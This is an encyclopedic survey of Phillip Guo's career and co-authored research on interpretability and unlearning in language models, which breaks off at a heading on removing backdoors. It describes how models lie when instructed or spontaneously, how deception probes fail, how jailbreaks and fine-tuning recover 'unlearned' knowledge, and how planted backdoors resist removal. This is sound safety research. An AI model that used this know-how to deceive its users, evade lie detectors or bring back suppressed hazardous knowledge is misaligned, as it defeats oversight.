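# Phillip Guo: career and research on interpretability and unlearning in language models

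## Education, MATS and co-authors

Phillip Guo is an early-career machine learning researcher who works on the safety of large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. He studied computer science at the University of Maryland and took part in MATS, a research programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors. Between 2023 and 2025 he co-wrote five papers on what happens inside these models and on how to change it. (He is not Philip Guo, the computer scientist at the University of California San Diego.)

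The five papers address two questions. The first is whether a model that gives a false answer still represents the true one internally, and whether a researcher can find where the false answer replaced it. The second is whether training a model to stop producing some piece of knowledge or harmful behaviour removes it or only hides it. The difference matters for safety because whatever is only hidden may return under an unusual prompt or after a little more training. All five papers have several authors, so the findings and opinions in them are not Guo's alone.

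### School, university and a first paper

Guo attended the Math, Science, and Computer Science Magnet Program at Montgomery Blair High School in Maryland, where his first publication began as a senior research project. The paper, *Bandit-Based Multi-Start Strategies for Global Continuous Optimization* (Guo and Fu, 2022), appeared at the Winter Simulation Conference when he was an undergraduate majoring in computer science at the University of Maryland. His co-author, Michael Fu, holds a chair at the university's business school and ran the conference's programme in 2011.

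The subject is finding the lowest point of a function when one can only measure its height at chosen points. Gradient descent, the standard method, takes small steps downhill and often ends in a local dip far from the lowest point overall. A common remedy is to start many searches from random places. But each step requires measurements, and a single measurement may mean running a slow simulation, so one has to choose which searches to continue next.

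Guo and Fu treated this as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler facing slot machines with unknown payouts must divide the coins between trying new machines and playing the best one so far. Each search is a machine, or "arm", and a batch of ten downhill steps is one pull. They point out that the fit is imperfect, because a search gains less as it nears the bottom of its dip, so its rewards keep changing. They tried two ways of scoring a search. Their "Restless" model uses its recent rate of improvement and gives older steps less weight. Their "Traditional" model uses the value at the last point the search reached.

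They fed these scores into two existing allocation rules. Upper Confidence Bound (UCB) picks the arms with the highest value of

R + c · σ · √(ln N / n)

where R is the arm's estimated reward, σ the spread of its rewards, n the number of samples it has had, N the number all arms have had together, and c a constant. The second term grows for arms with few samples, so a neglected search eventually gets another chance. The alternative, Optimal Computing Budget Allocation, works out how many samples each arm ought to have for the best odds of identifying the winner, then serves whichever arm has fallen furthest behind. Guo and Fu ran every pairing in a "Constant" version, with a fixed number of searches, and an "Expanding" version that adds a new search each round. That makes eight strategies.

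They compared the eight strategies with older methods on three artificial functions with many local dips, in 2, 5, 10 and 20 dimensions, with and without random noise. Each result averages 2,500 trials of 10,000 function evaluations. The Traditional UCB strategies did best in six of the eight combinations of dimension and noise, and came second in the other two to MetaMax, which György and Kocsis published in 2011. Expanding versions tended to do better in 2 and 5 dimensions, and constant ones in 10 and 20. Guo and Fu suggest that high-dimensional functions have so many dips that a new starting point is rarely useful.

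The paper is careful but modest in scope. Its scores only rank the strategies against each other, and it leaves real applications and mathematical guarantees to future research. Little of it carries over to Guo's later work on language models, apart from gradient descent, which is also used to train them.

### The move to language models, and MATS

By the autumn of 2023 Guo was working on language models. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023), released in October, described a way to read and change concepts such as honesty inside a model. *Localizing Lying in Llama* (Campbell, Ren and Guo, 2023) followed in November and looked for the parts of Meta's Llama 2 chat model that matter when it is prompted to lie. The second project started at ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, which trains people who want to do technical work on AI safety. The computer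 science bibliography dblp lists both papers and the optimization paper on its page *Phillip Guo*, which is evidence that the same person worked on all three.

Guo next took part in MATS, whose name once stood for ML Alignment and Theory Scholars. The main programme gives participants ten to twelve weeks of full-time research under a mentor, with at least an hour of meetings a week, plus workshops and talks. Those who do well can apply for a funded extension of six to twelve months. MATS's page for the Winter 2023-24 cohort lists Guo as a fellow on two papers. According to MATS, that cohort had 63 participants (then called "scholars", now "fellows") and 20 mentors. About 429 people had applied, and almost half of those in the cohort were students. It was also the first cohort to have research managers, who checked in with fellows every week and reported to the mentors.

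Both MATS papers concern whether training really removes what it is supposed to remove. In *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested a model that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Ewart, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained models to behave well while an adversary disturbed their internal activations.

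Guo also did part of a third project during MATS, on which components of a model to change when removing or replacing a fact. An early version, *Robust Unlearning via Mechanistic Localizations* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024), appeared at a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) followed as a longer preprint and was published in the main ICML proceedings in July 2025.

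| Date | Paper | Venue | Guo's place among the authors | Printed affiliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Guo and Fu, *Bandit-Based Multi-Start Strategies* | Winter Simulation Conference | First of 2 | University of Maryland |
| October 2023 | Zou and colleagues, *Representation Engineering* | Preprint | Fifth of 21; one of five with a star for equal contribution | University of Maryland |
| November 2023 | Campbell and colleagues, *Localizing Lying in Llama* | Preprint | Third of 3, all equal | University of Maryland |
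| February 2024 | Lynch and colleagues, *Eight Methods* | Preprint | Second of 5; one of three equal first authors | MATS, University of Maryland |
| 2024 | Sheshadri and colleagues, *Latent Adversarial Training* | Preprint | Third of 11; one of six core contributors | MATS, University of Maryland |
| 2024–2025 | Guo and colleagues, *Mechanistic Unlearning* | ICML workshop 2024; preprint 2024; ICML 2025 | First of 5, equal with Syed | University of Maryland (on the 2024 preprint) |

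Readers can infer little about who did what from Guo's position in these lists. Coin flips decided the order of the first authors on *Eight Methods* and *Mechanistic Unlearning*, and the latent adversarial training paper describes the order of its core contributors as semi-random.

### Co-authors

James Campbell, then at Cornell University, and Richard Ren, at the University of Pennsylvania, worked with Guo on both 2023 papers. *Representation Engineering*'s lead author, Andy Zou, was at Carnegie Mellon University and the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that supplied computing resources for some of Guo's later work.

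Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, of the computer science and AI laboratory at MIT, are the senior authors on both MATS papers. Casper and Zou were mentors in that cohort. Casper also advised on *Mechanistic Unlearning* but is not an author. Among the fellows, Guo worked most often with Aidan Ewart of the University of Bristol, who co-wrote *Eight Methods*, the latent adversarial training paper and *Mechanistic Unlearning*. Aengus Lynch of University College London co-wrote *Eight Methods* and the latent adversarial training paper. Abhay Sheshadri of the Georgia Institute of Technology co-wrote the latent adversarial training paper and *Mechanistic Unlearning*.

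Aaquib Syed, who contributed equally with Guo to *Mechanistic Unlearning*, was also a researcher at Maryland. He had already written with Can Rager and Arthur Conmy about fast ways to find the model components that matter for a task, a problem close to the one in *Mechanistic Unlearning*. The paper's last author, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite, works at Google DeepMind.

### Latest traces

Guo's latest known publication is the ICML paper, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2025). He has no known later papers, nor any known essays on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, where AI safety researchers often post informal work, though either may exist. His current job is unknown, and so is whether he completed his degree. His last recorded affiliation is the University of Maryland, on the 2024 preprint.

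Phillip Guo's profile on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, lists his interests as interpretability, unlearning and editing. In the most recent activity visible there, from around January 2025, Guo updated a dataset named after WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, and two sets of model files whose names refer to sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's internal numbers as a combination of a few features, in the hope that people can interpret each one. One of the file names also contains "bio", so he may have been trying to use such features to remove dangerous biological knowledge, though file names are weak evidence of this.

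### How a language model works, and what unlearning means

A language model takes in text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, which has 8,192 entries in the largest Llama 2 chat model, the one Campbell and colleagues studied. The list passes through a stack of layers, and each layer computes something from it and adds the result back in. The numbers produced along the way are the model's activations, and they differ for every text. Training determines the model's weights, which are separate numbers that stay fixed while the model is in use.

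Each layer has two main parts. The first is a group of attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another. In the sentence "The trophy would not fit in the case because it was too big", a head might move information about the trophy forward to the word "it". The large Llama model has 64 heads in every layer, and each outputs 128 numbers per position. The second part is the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer, which transforms the activations at each position separately.

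Much of a language model's factual knowledge appears to come from its MLP layers. Earlier interpretability research, which Guo and colleagues build on, suggests that when a text names an athlete, certain MLP layers add the athlete's sport to the activations at the name. Later components then move that information to the end of the sentence, where the model has to give the answer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability trace steps like these to find which components carry out which part of a computation.

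A probe is a simpler tool. To find out whether a model's activations contain information about whether a statement is true, a researcher runs many true and false statements through the model, saves the activations, and trains a small classifier on them. The classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results, and turns the sum into a probability that the statement is true. If it also does well on statements it wasn't trained on, the activations contain the information, but this doesn't prove that the model uses it. To test that, researchers change the activations and check whether the output changes.

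Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller, chosen set of data. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant that answers questions and refuses harmful requests. A good deal of evidence suggests that it changes less than one might hope. Sheshadri and colleagues cite Jain and others, who compare fine-tuning to altering a "wrapper" around abilities that stay in place. Lynch and colleagues cite Qi and others, who found that fine-tuning on as few as ten examples can largely undo a model's safety training.

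Unlearning aims to remove chosen knowledge or abilities from a trained model while keeping the rest. It began as a way to erase the influence of particular records for privacy and copyright reasons. Under a strict definition from Ginart and colleagues in 2019, the resulting model must match one trained from scratch without those records. Retraining a large language model for every deletion would be far too expensive, so researchers approximate the result by fine-tuning the model against the unwanted material or altering particular components directly. Work on language models has also shifted from removing individual records towards removing dangerous capabilities.

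Lynch and colleagues argue that a model should remain competitive on other tasks after unlearning, and that the loss of knowledge should be robust, so that an adversary cannot recover it. Robustness is much harder to check. A model that no longer answers a question in English may answer it in another format, or a probe may still find the answer in its activations. A little fine-tuning on some of the forgotten material can also bring back much of the rest, including facts that were not in the fine-tuning data.

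## How models represent honesty and lying

A language model may give a false answer because it lacks the right one, or because something leads it to answer falsely despite having the right one. Zou and colleagues call the first a failure of capability and the second dishonesty. By their definitions, a truthful model avoids stating falsehoods, while an honest model states what it believes, even if the belief is wrong. Checking answers against the facts doesn't show which failure occurred, so Guo and his coauthors also examined activations in both of his 2023 papers.

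### Finding a direction for honesty

Zou and colleagues start from a concept, such as honesty, and look for a direction in a layer's activations that represents it. They call this representation engineering. Mechanistic interpretability usually starts from single components and works upwards.

Their reading method, linear artificial tomography, begins with contrasting prompts. The researchers took true statements and asked the model to "Pretend you're an honest person making statements about the world", or a dishonest one, with the same statement as its reply. They cut the reply off after each token in turn and recorded the activations at the last token. Both versions end in the same words, so the difference between them should come mostly from the instruction. For each pair they computed

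d_i = (−1)^i · (h_i⁺ − h_i⁻) / ‖h_i⁺ − h_i⁻‖

where h_i⁺ and h_i⁻ are one layer's activations under the honest and dishonest prompts. The honesty direction v is the first principal component of these differences, which is roughly the unit vector u that makes Σ (u · d_i)² largest. The factor (−1)^i reverses every second difference. Principal component analysis starts by subtracting the average, and if all the differences pointed the same way, that step would remove the very thing the researchers want. Between 5 and 128 pairs are usually enough. The method needs labels only to pick the best layer and to decide which end of the direction means "honest".

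To read the model on a new text, one computes the score h · v. To steer it, one changes the activations while the model is writing:

h′ = h + αv

A positive α pushes the model towards honesty, and a negative α pushes it away. In a two-dimensional example with activations h = (3, 1) and honesty direction v = (0.8, 0.6), the honesty score is h · v = 3. Steering with α = 2 changes the activations to h + 2v = (4.6, 2.2) and raises the score to 5. In one demonstration, a model that normally names Mount Everest as the world's highest mountain said that the world's highest mountain was in the United States after the direction was subtracted.

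### Reading and steering on TruthfulQA

The honesty direction distinguished honest from dishonest instructions with over 90% accuracy on new examples. Zou and colleagues also tested it in scenarios that gave the model a motive to lie but no instruction to do so. In one, a version of the open chat model Vicuna was asked what it would tell the police after killing someone. It claimed self-defence, and the detector responded more strongly than when the model admitted to copying homework. These are single examples, though, with no error rate. In another example, the detector flagged the words "say that I did better" in an answer that recommended honesty. The score therefore partly reflects whether the text is about lying, as Zou and colleagues acknowledge.

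The main figures come from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. In its hardest multiple-choice version, the standard test counts the answer with the highest probability as the model's choice. Zou and colleagues compared this with asking the model to rate each answer's truthfulness in words, and with reading a direction for truthfulness that they extracted from at most a few dozen examples. They then steered the two smaller models and repeated the standard test.

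| Llama 2 chat model | Standard test | Asking for a rating | Reading the direction | Steering with a fixed direction | Steering with a contrast vector | Fine-tuned adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 31.0% | 32.2% | 55.0–58.9% | 34.1% | 47.9% | 42.3% |
| 13 billion | 35.9% | 50.3% | 49.6–54.2% | 42.4% | 54.0% | 47.5% |
| 70 billion | 29.9% | 59.2% | 65.9–69.8% | – | – | – |

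The fixed direction did only slightly better than ActAdd, an earlier steering method, which reached 33.7% and 38.8%. Most of the gain came from the contrast vector. To compute it, the researchers run each question with a request for a truthful answer and with a request for an untruthful one, then add the difference between the two sets of activations. This takes more than three times the computation. The adapters are small sets of extra weights trained to produce a similar shift with almost no extra computation when the model runs.

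Zou and colleagues conclude that the models often know the right answer and are dishonest about it. The claim about knowledge is well supported, at least for the 7- and 70-billion-parameter models. For the middle-sized model, reading the activations was hardly better than asking. Calling the models dishonest seems too strong, because the standard test measures which answer is the most probable text, and a misconception can be probable simply because people often repeat it. It's not obvious that a model scored this way is asserting anything.

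In a side experiment, the researchers compared several ways of finding a direction in the model's activations that represents how pleasant a situation is. Logistic regression, the usual kind of probe, produced the direction that classified situations best, but adding that direction to the activations hardly changed what the model wrote.

### Telling Llama 2 to lie

Campbell and colleagues wanted to rule out ignorance as the reason for a false answer. They took simple true-false statements on six topics, such as cities, animals and chemical elements, and kept only those that a much smaller Llama 2 model judged correctly with over 85% confidence. Then they told the 70-billion-parameter model either to be honest or to lie. Its accuracy reached about 95% or more with the best honest prompts and often fell below 5% with the best lying prompts. Guessing would score about 50%. To be wrong nearly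 every time, the model has to work out the right answer first, so the prompting results alone show that it has the knowledge.

When told to lie about a false statement, the model tended to begin with filler such as "That's simple!" before answering "true", which didn't work with a test that looks only at the next word. The researchers fixed this by writing the start of the reply themselves, for example "Oh that's an easy one! The statement is definitely". Most of the prompts worked poorly on the two smaller Llama 2 models.

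Next they trained a probe on each attention head to tell true statements from false ones under an honest prompt, and tested it under a lying prompt. In the early and middle layers many probes still worked, some with about 90% accuracy. After about layer 23, many fell far below chance, some to 10%. A probe that is wrong 90% of the time still separates true statements from false ones, but with the labels reversed. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the model first estimates whether the statement is true and then negates the result around layers 19 to 23.

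The later probes may reverse under a lying prompt because they detect the answer the model plans to give rather than its estimate of the truth, which could stay intact elsewhere in the model. Under an honest prompt, the model plans to answer "True" whenever it judges a statement true, so a probe trained there could be detecting either. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) give this explanation some support. They found that linear probes could predict the True or False answer in two newer models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, whether the instructions were truthful, neutral or deceptive. Campbell and colleagues say that the reversal might concern truth, intent or just the answer word.

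### Activation patching

The researchers used activation patching to test which attention heads matter for the lie. Suppose the statement is "Gold is a metal". Under the honest prompt the model answers "True", and the researchers save the outputs of some attention heads. Under the lying prompt it answers "False". They then run the lying prompt again, replace the same heads' outputs with the saved ones, and let the model compute everything else as usual. If it now answers "True", those outputs are enough to undo the lie.

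Patching all the heads in layers 19 to 23 raised the lying model's accuracy from 2% to 63%. To find out which heads mattered, Campbell and colleagues left each of the 320 out of the patch in turn and tested the model on 50 statements about science. Only 46 heads, or 0.9% of those in the whole model, lowered accuracy when left out. Patching only these 46 worked better than patching all 320, raising accuracy on the full set of science statements to 83%. The researchers suspect that some of the other heads counteracted the correction.

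A third method, which erased linear information about truth from five layers at a time, gave similar results. Erasing it from layers 19 to 23 again had a large effect on accuracy, but so did erasing it from layers 25 to 29.

The team chose the 46 heads using one topic and one lying prompt, then tested them on other topics and prompts. The figures below are for science statements, with patching in both directions.

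| Instruction to lie | Lying | Lying, patched from honest | Honest | Honest, patched from lying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always give the wrong answer (used to choose the heads) | 4.4% | 83.0% | 96.2% | 19.5% |
| Answer "in a lying manner" | 2.5% | 98.1% | 99.4% | 32.7% |
| Manipulate the user with incorrect answers | 2.5% | 78.0% | 96.2% | 18.2% |
| Answer "in a deceptive manner" | 8.2% | 88.7% | 96.2% | 71.1% |

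After patching, the model told to lie answered correctly more than half the time in 20 of the 24 combinations of these four prompts and six topics. The four exceptions all involved inventions and chemical elements, where the honest model also did worse. Patching was less reliable at making an honest model lie. Accuracy fell below 50% in 14 of the 24 combinations, but in none of the six that used the "deceptive manner" prompt. Campbell and colleagues, who presented the work at the SoLaR workshop of the machine learning conference NeurIPS, describe the patching as working both ways, which is true mostly for some prompts.

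The heads' role is less certain than their importance. Their saved outputs might carry the instruction to be honest, an estimate of the truth, or the answer "True". Patching only the last token barely helped (8.8%), while patching the last 25 gave the full 83%, so the heads aren't just delivering a finished answer at the end. A useful test would be to patch from an honest run on a different statement with the opposite truth value. The model should then judge its own statement correctly if the heads carry the instruction, or copy the other statement's answer, which would be wrong, if they carry the answer.

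Later work supports the broader finding that a few heads matter a great deal for lying on request. *Interpretability of LLM Deception* reports a sparse set of layers and heads responsible for lying across 20 chat models from four families. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) also traces lying to a few heads and reports that disabling them selectively reduces deception in more practical settings.

### Instructed lies and chosen ones

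In the patching experiments, the model lied only when instructed to. A model that deceives its users without being asked would worry people far more, and its internal mechanisms might be different. Glover's Substack post *Caught and Corrected* raises this objection to Campbell and colleagues by name, arguing that activations from instructed lies may reflect compliance with the word "lie" instead of deception.

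The original data suggest that the 46 heads respond partly to how the user words the request, though the evidence comes from only one prompt. That prompt asks the model to answer "in an inaccurate manner" and mentions neither lying nor deceit. It produced wrong answers just as reliably, but patching the heads corrected only 44% of the science answers, compared with 88% for "in a lying manner" with the same opening to the reply. With a different opening the gap was smaller, at 74% compared with 98%.

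A model's willingness to lie on request is also a poor predictor of how often it will lie unasked. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) gave models an incentive to deceive, with or without instructions to do so. In one low-trust condition, Gemini 2.5 Flash lied 9% of the time without instructions and 88% with them. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the figures were 53% and 86%.

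*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) makes the most direct comparison of how a model represents the two kinds of lie, using Llama 3.1 70B. The directions for instructed and spontaneous deception had a cosine similarity of about 0.5, where 1 means the same direction and chance is about 0.01. Probes trained on spontaneous deception recognised the instructed kind with 98% accuracy, while probes trained on instructed deception recognised the spontaneous kind with at most 89% accuracy. Instructed-lie probes meant to distinguish fabrication from omission recognised only 16% of spontaneous fabrications. These results partly support Glover's worry, but they also show that the model represents the two kinds of deception in partly similar ways.

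For steering, the advantage was reversed. Subtracting the direction derived from instructed fabrications turned 97% of spontaneous fabrications into honest answers, compared with 86% for the direction derived from spontaneous ones and 35% for random directions. The best steering directions came from the last token of the prompt, where a probe for spontaneous deception did hardly better than chance. Reading and steering also worked best in different places in Zou and colleagues' side experiment. Luikham tested one model, and few of its spontaneous answers were fabrications before steering.

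### Can probes catch lies in practice?

Wang, Zhang and Sun (2025), in *When Thinking LLMs Lie*, applied linear artificial tomography to models that reason in writing before they answer, and detected deception with 89% accuracy. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters, but reached 70–80% accuracy on models above 7 billion and over 90% on reasoning versions. They also found between 20 and nearly 100 separate directions that encode deception, depending on the model, which suggests that honesty is not represented by a single direction.

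*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, set a harder test. The researchers fine-tuned models to hold a belief and deny it. One model assumed every user was a woman and used feminine forms when translating into French, but claimed not to know the user's gender when asked. The researchers kept only cases where the model's written reasoning showed the belief, because a model that has only learned to recite a false sentence isn't lying.

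One of their detectors was a probe that Goldowsky-Dill and others published in 2025. Like Zou and colleagues' method, it is trained on factual statements under honest and deceptive prompts. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on lies and on honest replies, where 0.5 is chance) fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on the fine-tuned models. A new probe, which reads the activations as the model answers the question "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65. Another AI that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but the researchers had used that same reasoning to select the cases.

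The first probe still scored a randomly chosen lie above a randomly chosen honest reply 75% of the time, down from 91%, so part of the problem is where to set the threshold for flagging a lie. Cooney and colleagues found a related error in the original work. The original paper reported catching 96% of lies in one test with 1% false alarms, but this dropped to 73% when the threshold was calculated as the paper described. The probe also did badly when the gender-hiding behaviour came from a prompt, so fine-tuning can't be the whole explanation. Cooney and colleagues think probes may still be useful as one of several tools in an audit, but that high-confidence claims about what a model believes are far from possible.

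### Steering compared with prompting

Steering a model's activations is useful mainly if it works better than instructing the model to be honest. Zou and colleagues report that asking the model to be more truthful did not improve its standard TruthfulQA score. Later evidence is mixed. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for steering towards many different concepts, found that simple baselines beat steering with the features of sparse autoencoders. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) partly rebut this. Steering came close to the benchmark's fine-tuning reference when they used labelled data to choose the features. Steering can therefore work, but its success depends heavily on how researchers choose the direction.

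Results are better for honesty in particular. *AntiPaSTO* reports beating prompting by a wide margin on a test of everyday dilemmas, though with a model of only 1 billion parameters. On MASK, a benchmark that separates honesty from knowledge, *Restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering* reports that steering with a single direction raised the honesty score of Llama 3.3 70B from 53.6% to 81.2%. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* improved scores on the same benchmark in six of seven models by varying the steering strength across layers. It compared this method with unsteered models and single-layer steering, so it doesn't show whether a good prompt would have done as well.

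Large models can also recover from steering while it continues. In an example from *Endogenous Steering Resistance in Language Models* (2026), researchers asked Llama 3.3 70B a question about probability while steering it towards the topic of body positions. The model began writing about body positions, then corrected itself and returned to the mathematics. This example does not show whether a model would resist steering towards honesty in the same way, which matters more for safety.

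## Testing unlearning and training against disturbed activations

Unlearning can remove knowledge from a model or only suppress it. The model fails to answer ordinary test questions in either case, so researchers have to try to recover the knowledge. Removed knowledge would have to be taught again fact by fact, so if it returns more easily than that, the training only suppressed it. *Eight Methods* applies this idea to a well-known model, and the latent adversarial training paper seeks a form of training that removes knowledge more thoroughly.

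### Eight tests of the "Who's Harry Potter" model

Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich released the "Who's Harry Potter" model in 2023. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on Harry Potter text in which generic words replaced the names and terms specific to the books. Given a passage in which Ron casts a spell by accident, the original model wrote that Hermione shrank, while the fine-tuned model wrote that a portal opened in the living room.

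Eldan and Russinovich scored such continuations with a measure called Familiarity. GPT-4 grades each continuation from 0 to 3, depending on whether it mentions anything from the books that the prompt did not. A 3 counts as one point, a 2 as a fifth of a point and anything lower as nothing, and Familiarity is the average of these points. The unlearned model scored 0.09, 77% below the original model's score.

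Lynch and colleagues suspected that the Familiarity score overstated how much this model had forgotten. The training taught it to avoid Harry Potter vocabulary, which is mostly what Familiarity counts, so the model could score low and still know the plot. Of the 17 earlier unlearning papers the team surveyed, none had tested models with other languages or jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's training), and only one had tried fine-tuning.

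| Test | What the researchers did | Result for the unlearned model |
|---|---|---|
| Other languages | Translated the prompts into Spanish and Russian | Familiarity fell for both models and stayed lower than the original's |
| Jailbreaks | Added one of two persuasive prompts | Familiarity rose modestly |
| Hints in the prompt | Added the first lines of the first book, or a summary of the series | Familiarity rose |
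| Fine-tuning | Trained on 800 or 8,000 sentences from the first three books | With 8,000, Familiarity came close to the original's starting score |
| Trivia | Asked questions from a set of 1,239 | Better than the original on short answers, not far behind on two-way choices |
| Probes | Trained probes to find the right answer in the activations | As accurate as in the original on easy questions, slightly less on hard ones |
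| Simple instruction | Told the original model to act as if it knew nothing about Harry Potter | The original's Familiarity fell, but not as low as the unlearned model's |
| Side effects | Measured Familiarity with five related subjects | Lower on four, including English mythology and the making of the films |

The short-answer trivia results are the best evidence of suppression. The researchers gave the model no new Harry Potter text, and it still answered at least as well as the original model. The probes also suggest suppression, although a model might answer the easy questions correctly without having been trained on the books, because the wrong option in each has less to do with Harry Potter.

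The fine-tuning result is harder to interpret. Eight thousand sentences is about a tenth of the series, and a continuation gets the top score for any name found only in the books, so part of the rise could come from new learning. Training a model that had never seen Harry Potter on the same sentences would show how much. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) describes a set-up that allows this kind of check. Its fine-tuning tests use questions about 200 invented authors and a model released before those authors were invented, so the model can't have learned the answers in its original training.

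The training also lowered the model's score on English mythology, which was outside its target, while leaving many facts about Harry Potter in place. Familiarity may exaggerate that loss too. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) applies related tests to newer methods. It scores each method by the most successful of several jailbreaks and adds questions on subjects closely related to the forgotten one.

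Eldan and Russinovich wrote that they "effectively erase" the model's ability to produce or recall Harry Potter content. *Making an LLM forget is harder than it seems*, a post on the Shostack + Friends Blog, describes a much less formal test in which the model was asked what a muggle is. It correctly explained that a muggle is a person without magic in the Harry Potter books, but attributed the books to Terry Pratchett.

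### Training against disturbed activations

All five *Eight Methods* authors also worked on a possible remedy, latent adversarial training (LAT), which is a variant of adversarial training. In adversarial training, developers search for prompts that make a model misbehave and then train it to behave well on them. Nobody can search all possible prompts, so the model may only learn to resist the ones that were found. LAT disturbs the model's activations directly instead of searching for prompts. If a harmful ability remains in the weights, a suitable disturbance may trigger it even when nobody knows a prompt that would.

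Let f be the part of the model that turns a prompt x into activations, and g the part that turns those activations into a reply. For each prompt there is a good reply y, such as a refusal, and a bad reply ỹ. The loss L is small when the model gives the reply a high probability. Training then alternates between two steps:

Inner step: find the disturbance δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, that minimises L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ)

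Outer step: keep δ fixed and change the weights to minimise L(g(f(x) + δ), y)

The inner step searches for the small push that makes the bad reply most likely, and the outer step trains the model to give the good reply despite that push. The limit ε matters because a large enough push could make any model write anything.

Suppose that a single number decides whether a model refuses, and that it refuses whenever the number is above 0. A harmful request gives 0.5. The adversary may move the number by up to 0.8, so it moves it to −0.3 and the model complies. The outer step then changes the weights until the same request gives, say, 1.1. The adversary can now get no lower than 0.3, and the model refuses. This training could also raise the number above 0 for harmless requests, and the model would then refuse everything. To prevent this, Sheshadri and colleagues mix in ordinary conversations with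 no disturbance, or penalise changes in how the model answers them.

This version is called targeted because the adversary is optimised to produce a particular bad reply. Sankaranarayanan and others used the older, untargeted version on image classifiers in 2018, and *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) applied it to failures that developers had not foreseen. The untargeted inner step maximises L(g(f(x) + δ), y), which only makes the good reply less likely. With a single number, the two versions are equivalent, since a model that doesn't refuse must comply. A real model can also fail to refuse by writing nonsense, which may be all that an untargeted adversary produces.

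Casper and colleagues used the disturbances to stand in for inputs that nobody has thought of yet, and didn't expect real attackers to alter activations directly. For images, LAT improved the trade-off between accuracy and resistance to new attacks by 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did. For a text classifier, the advantage was about 1%. The team also planted the same eight backdoors (hidden triggers that set off unwanted behaviour) in Llama 2 in two experiments with different training datasets. LAT removed the backdoors better with one dataset, and adversarial training on word embeddings (the model's first layer of numbers) did better with the other. With both methods, some runs entrenched the backdoors further.

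### Resistance to jailbreaks

Sheshadri and colleagues tried targeted LAT on three problems, each time adding it to an existing method. For jailbreaks, they started with refusal training, which makes refusals more likely and harmful replies less likely. They then added adversarial training on word embeddings, and finally LAT at four of the model's layers. Their main comparison was with R2D2, which uses a computer search to find strings of characters that break the model's refusals and trains the model against them. Each search takes many passes through the model, so R2D2 requires a great deal of computation.

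The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. The first four rows show how often attacks succeeded. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and MT-Bench measures conversation quality on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Original model | Refusal training | R2D2 | Refusal training + embeddings | Refusal training + embeddings + LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another model rewrites the request | 17.7% | 12.2% | 6.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% |
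| The attacker starts the reply | 27.7% | 10.6% | 7.3% | 4.3% | 2.9% |
| Automated search | 16.8% | 21.0% | 0.7% | 1.9% | 0.7% |
| Automated search with many examples | 20.8% | 10.2% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| MMLU | 46.4% | 45.6% | 44.1% | 44.8% | 45.4% |
| MT-Bench | 0.633 | 0.632 | 0.569 | 0.622 | 0.586 |
| Harmless requests answered | 97.6% | 93.6% | 93.8% | 94.4% | 96.2% |
| Relative training computation | – | 1 | 6,558 | 9 | 9 |

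The full method matched or beat R2D2 on nearly everything with about 700 times less computation. Most of that advantage came from embedding training alone, which used the same amount of computation and brought the success rate of every attack down to 4.3% or less. Adding LAT lowered those rates by at most another 1.4 percentage points. LAT's contribution looks larger with a second automated grader, which counts more replies as harmful. With that grader, LAT cut the success rate of rewritten requests from 17.7% to 5.0%.

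In an experiment on Llama 3 8B, attacks in which the attacker wrote the start of the reply succeeded 6.8% of the time after targeted LAT, 13.5% after plain refusal training and 37.5% after untargeted LAT. Targeted LAT lowered the model's MMLU score from 63.9% to 61.3%, while untargeted LAT barely lowered it. Some jailbreaks still worked on the targeted model, including one the researchers found by hand.

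LAT plays a smaller role in later evaluations. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) added it to circuit breaking, a defence that disrupts a model's activations when it processes dangerous material. Circuit breaking performed about equally overall with and without LAT, though the version with LAT tended to resist some prompt attacks better. This is consistent with the Llama 2 results, where LAT slightly improved an already good defence. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) makes a more favourable claim, but it is about refusal, and a model that represents refusal better may still have all the knowledge it refuses to share.

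Low success rates against a handful of attacks are also weak evidence of robustness to attacks nobody has tried. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) presents LAT as a more general method than ordinary adversarial training. It also cites a warning from security researcher Nicholas Carlini that it's unclear how to check that a language model is robust, because searching for adversarial text is hard.

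### Removing backdoors without the trigger

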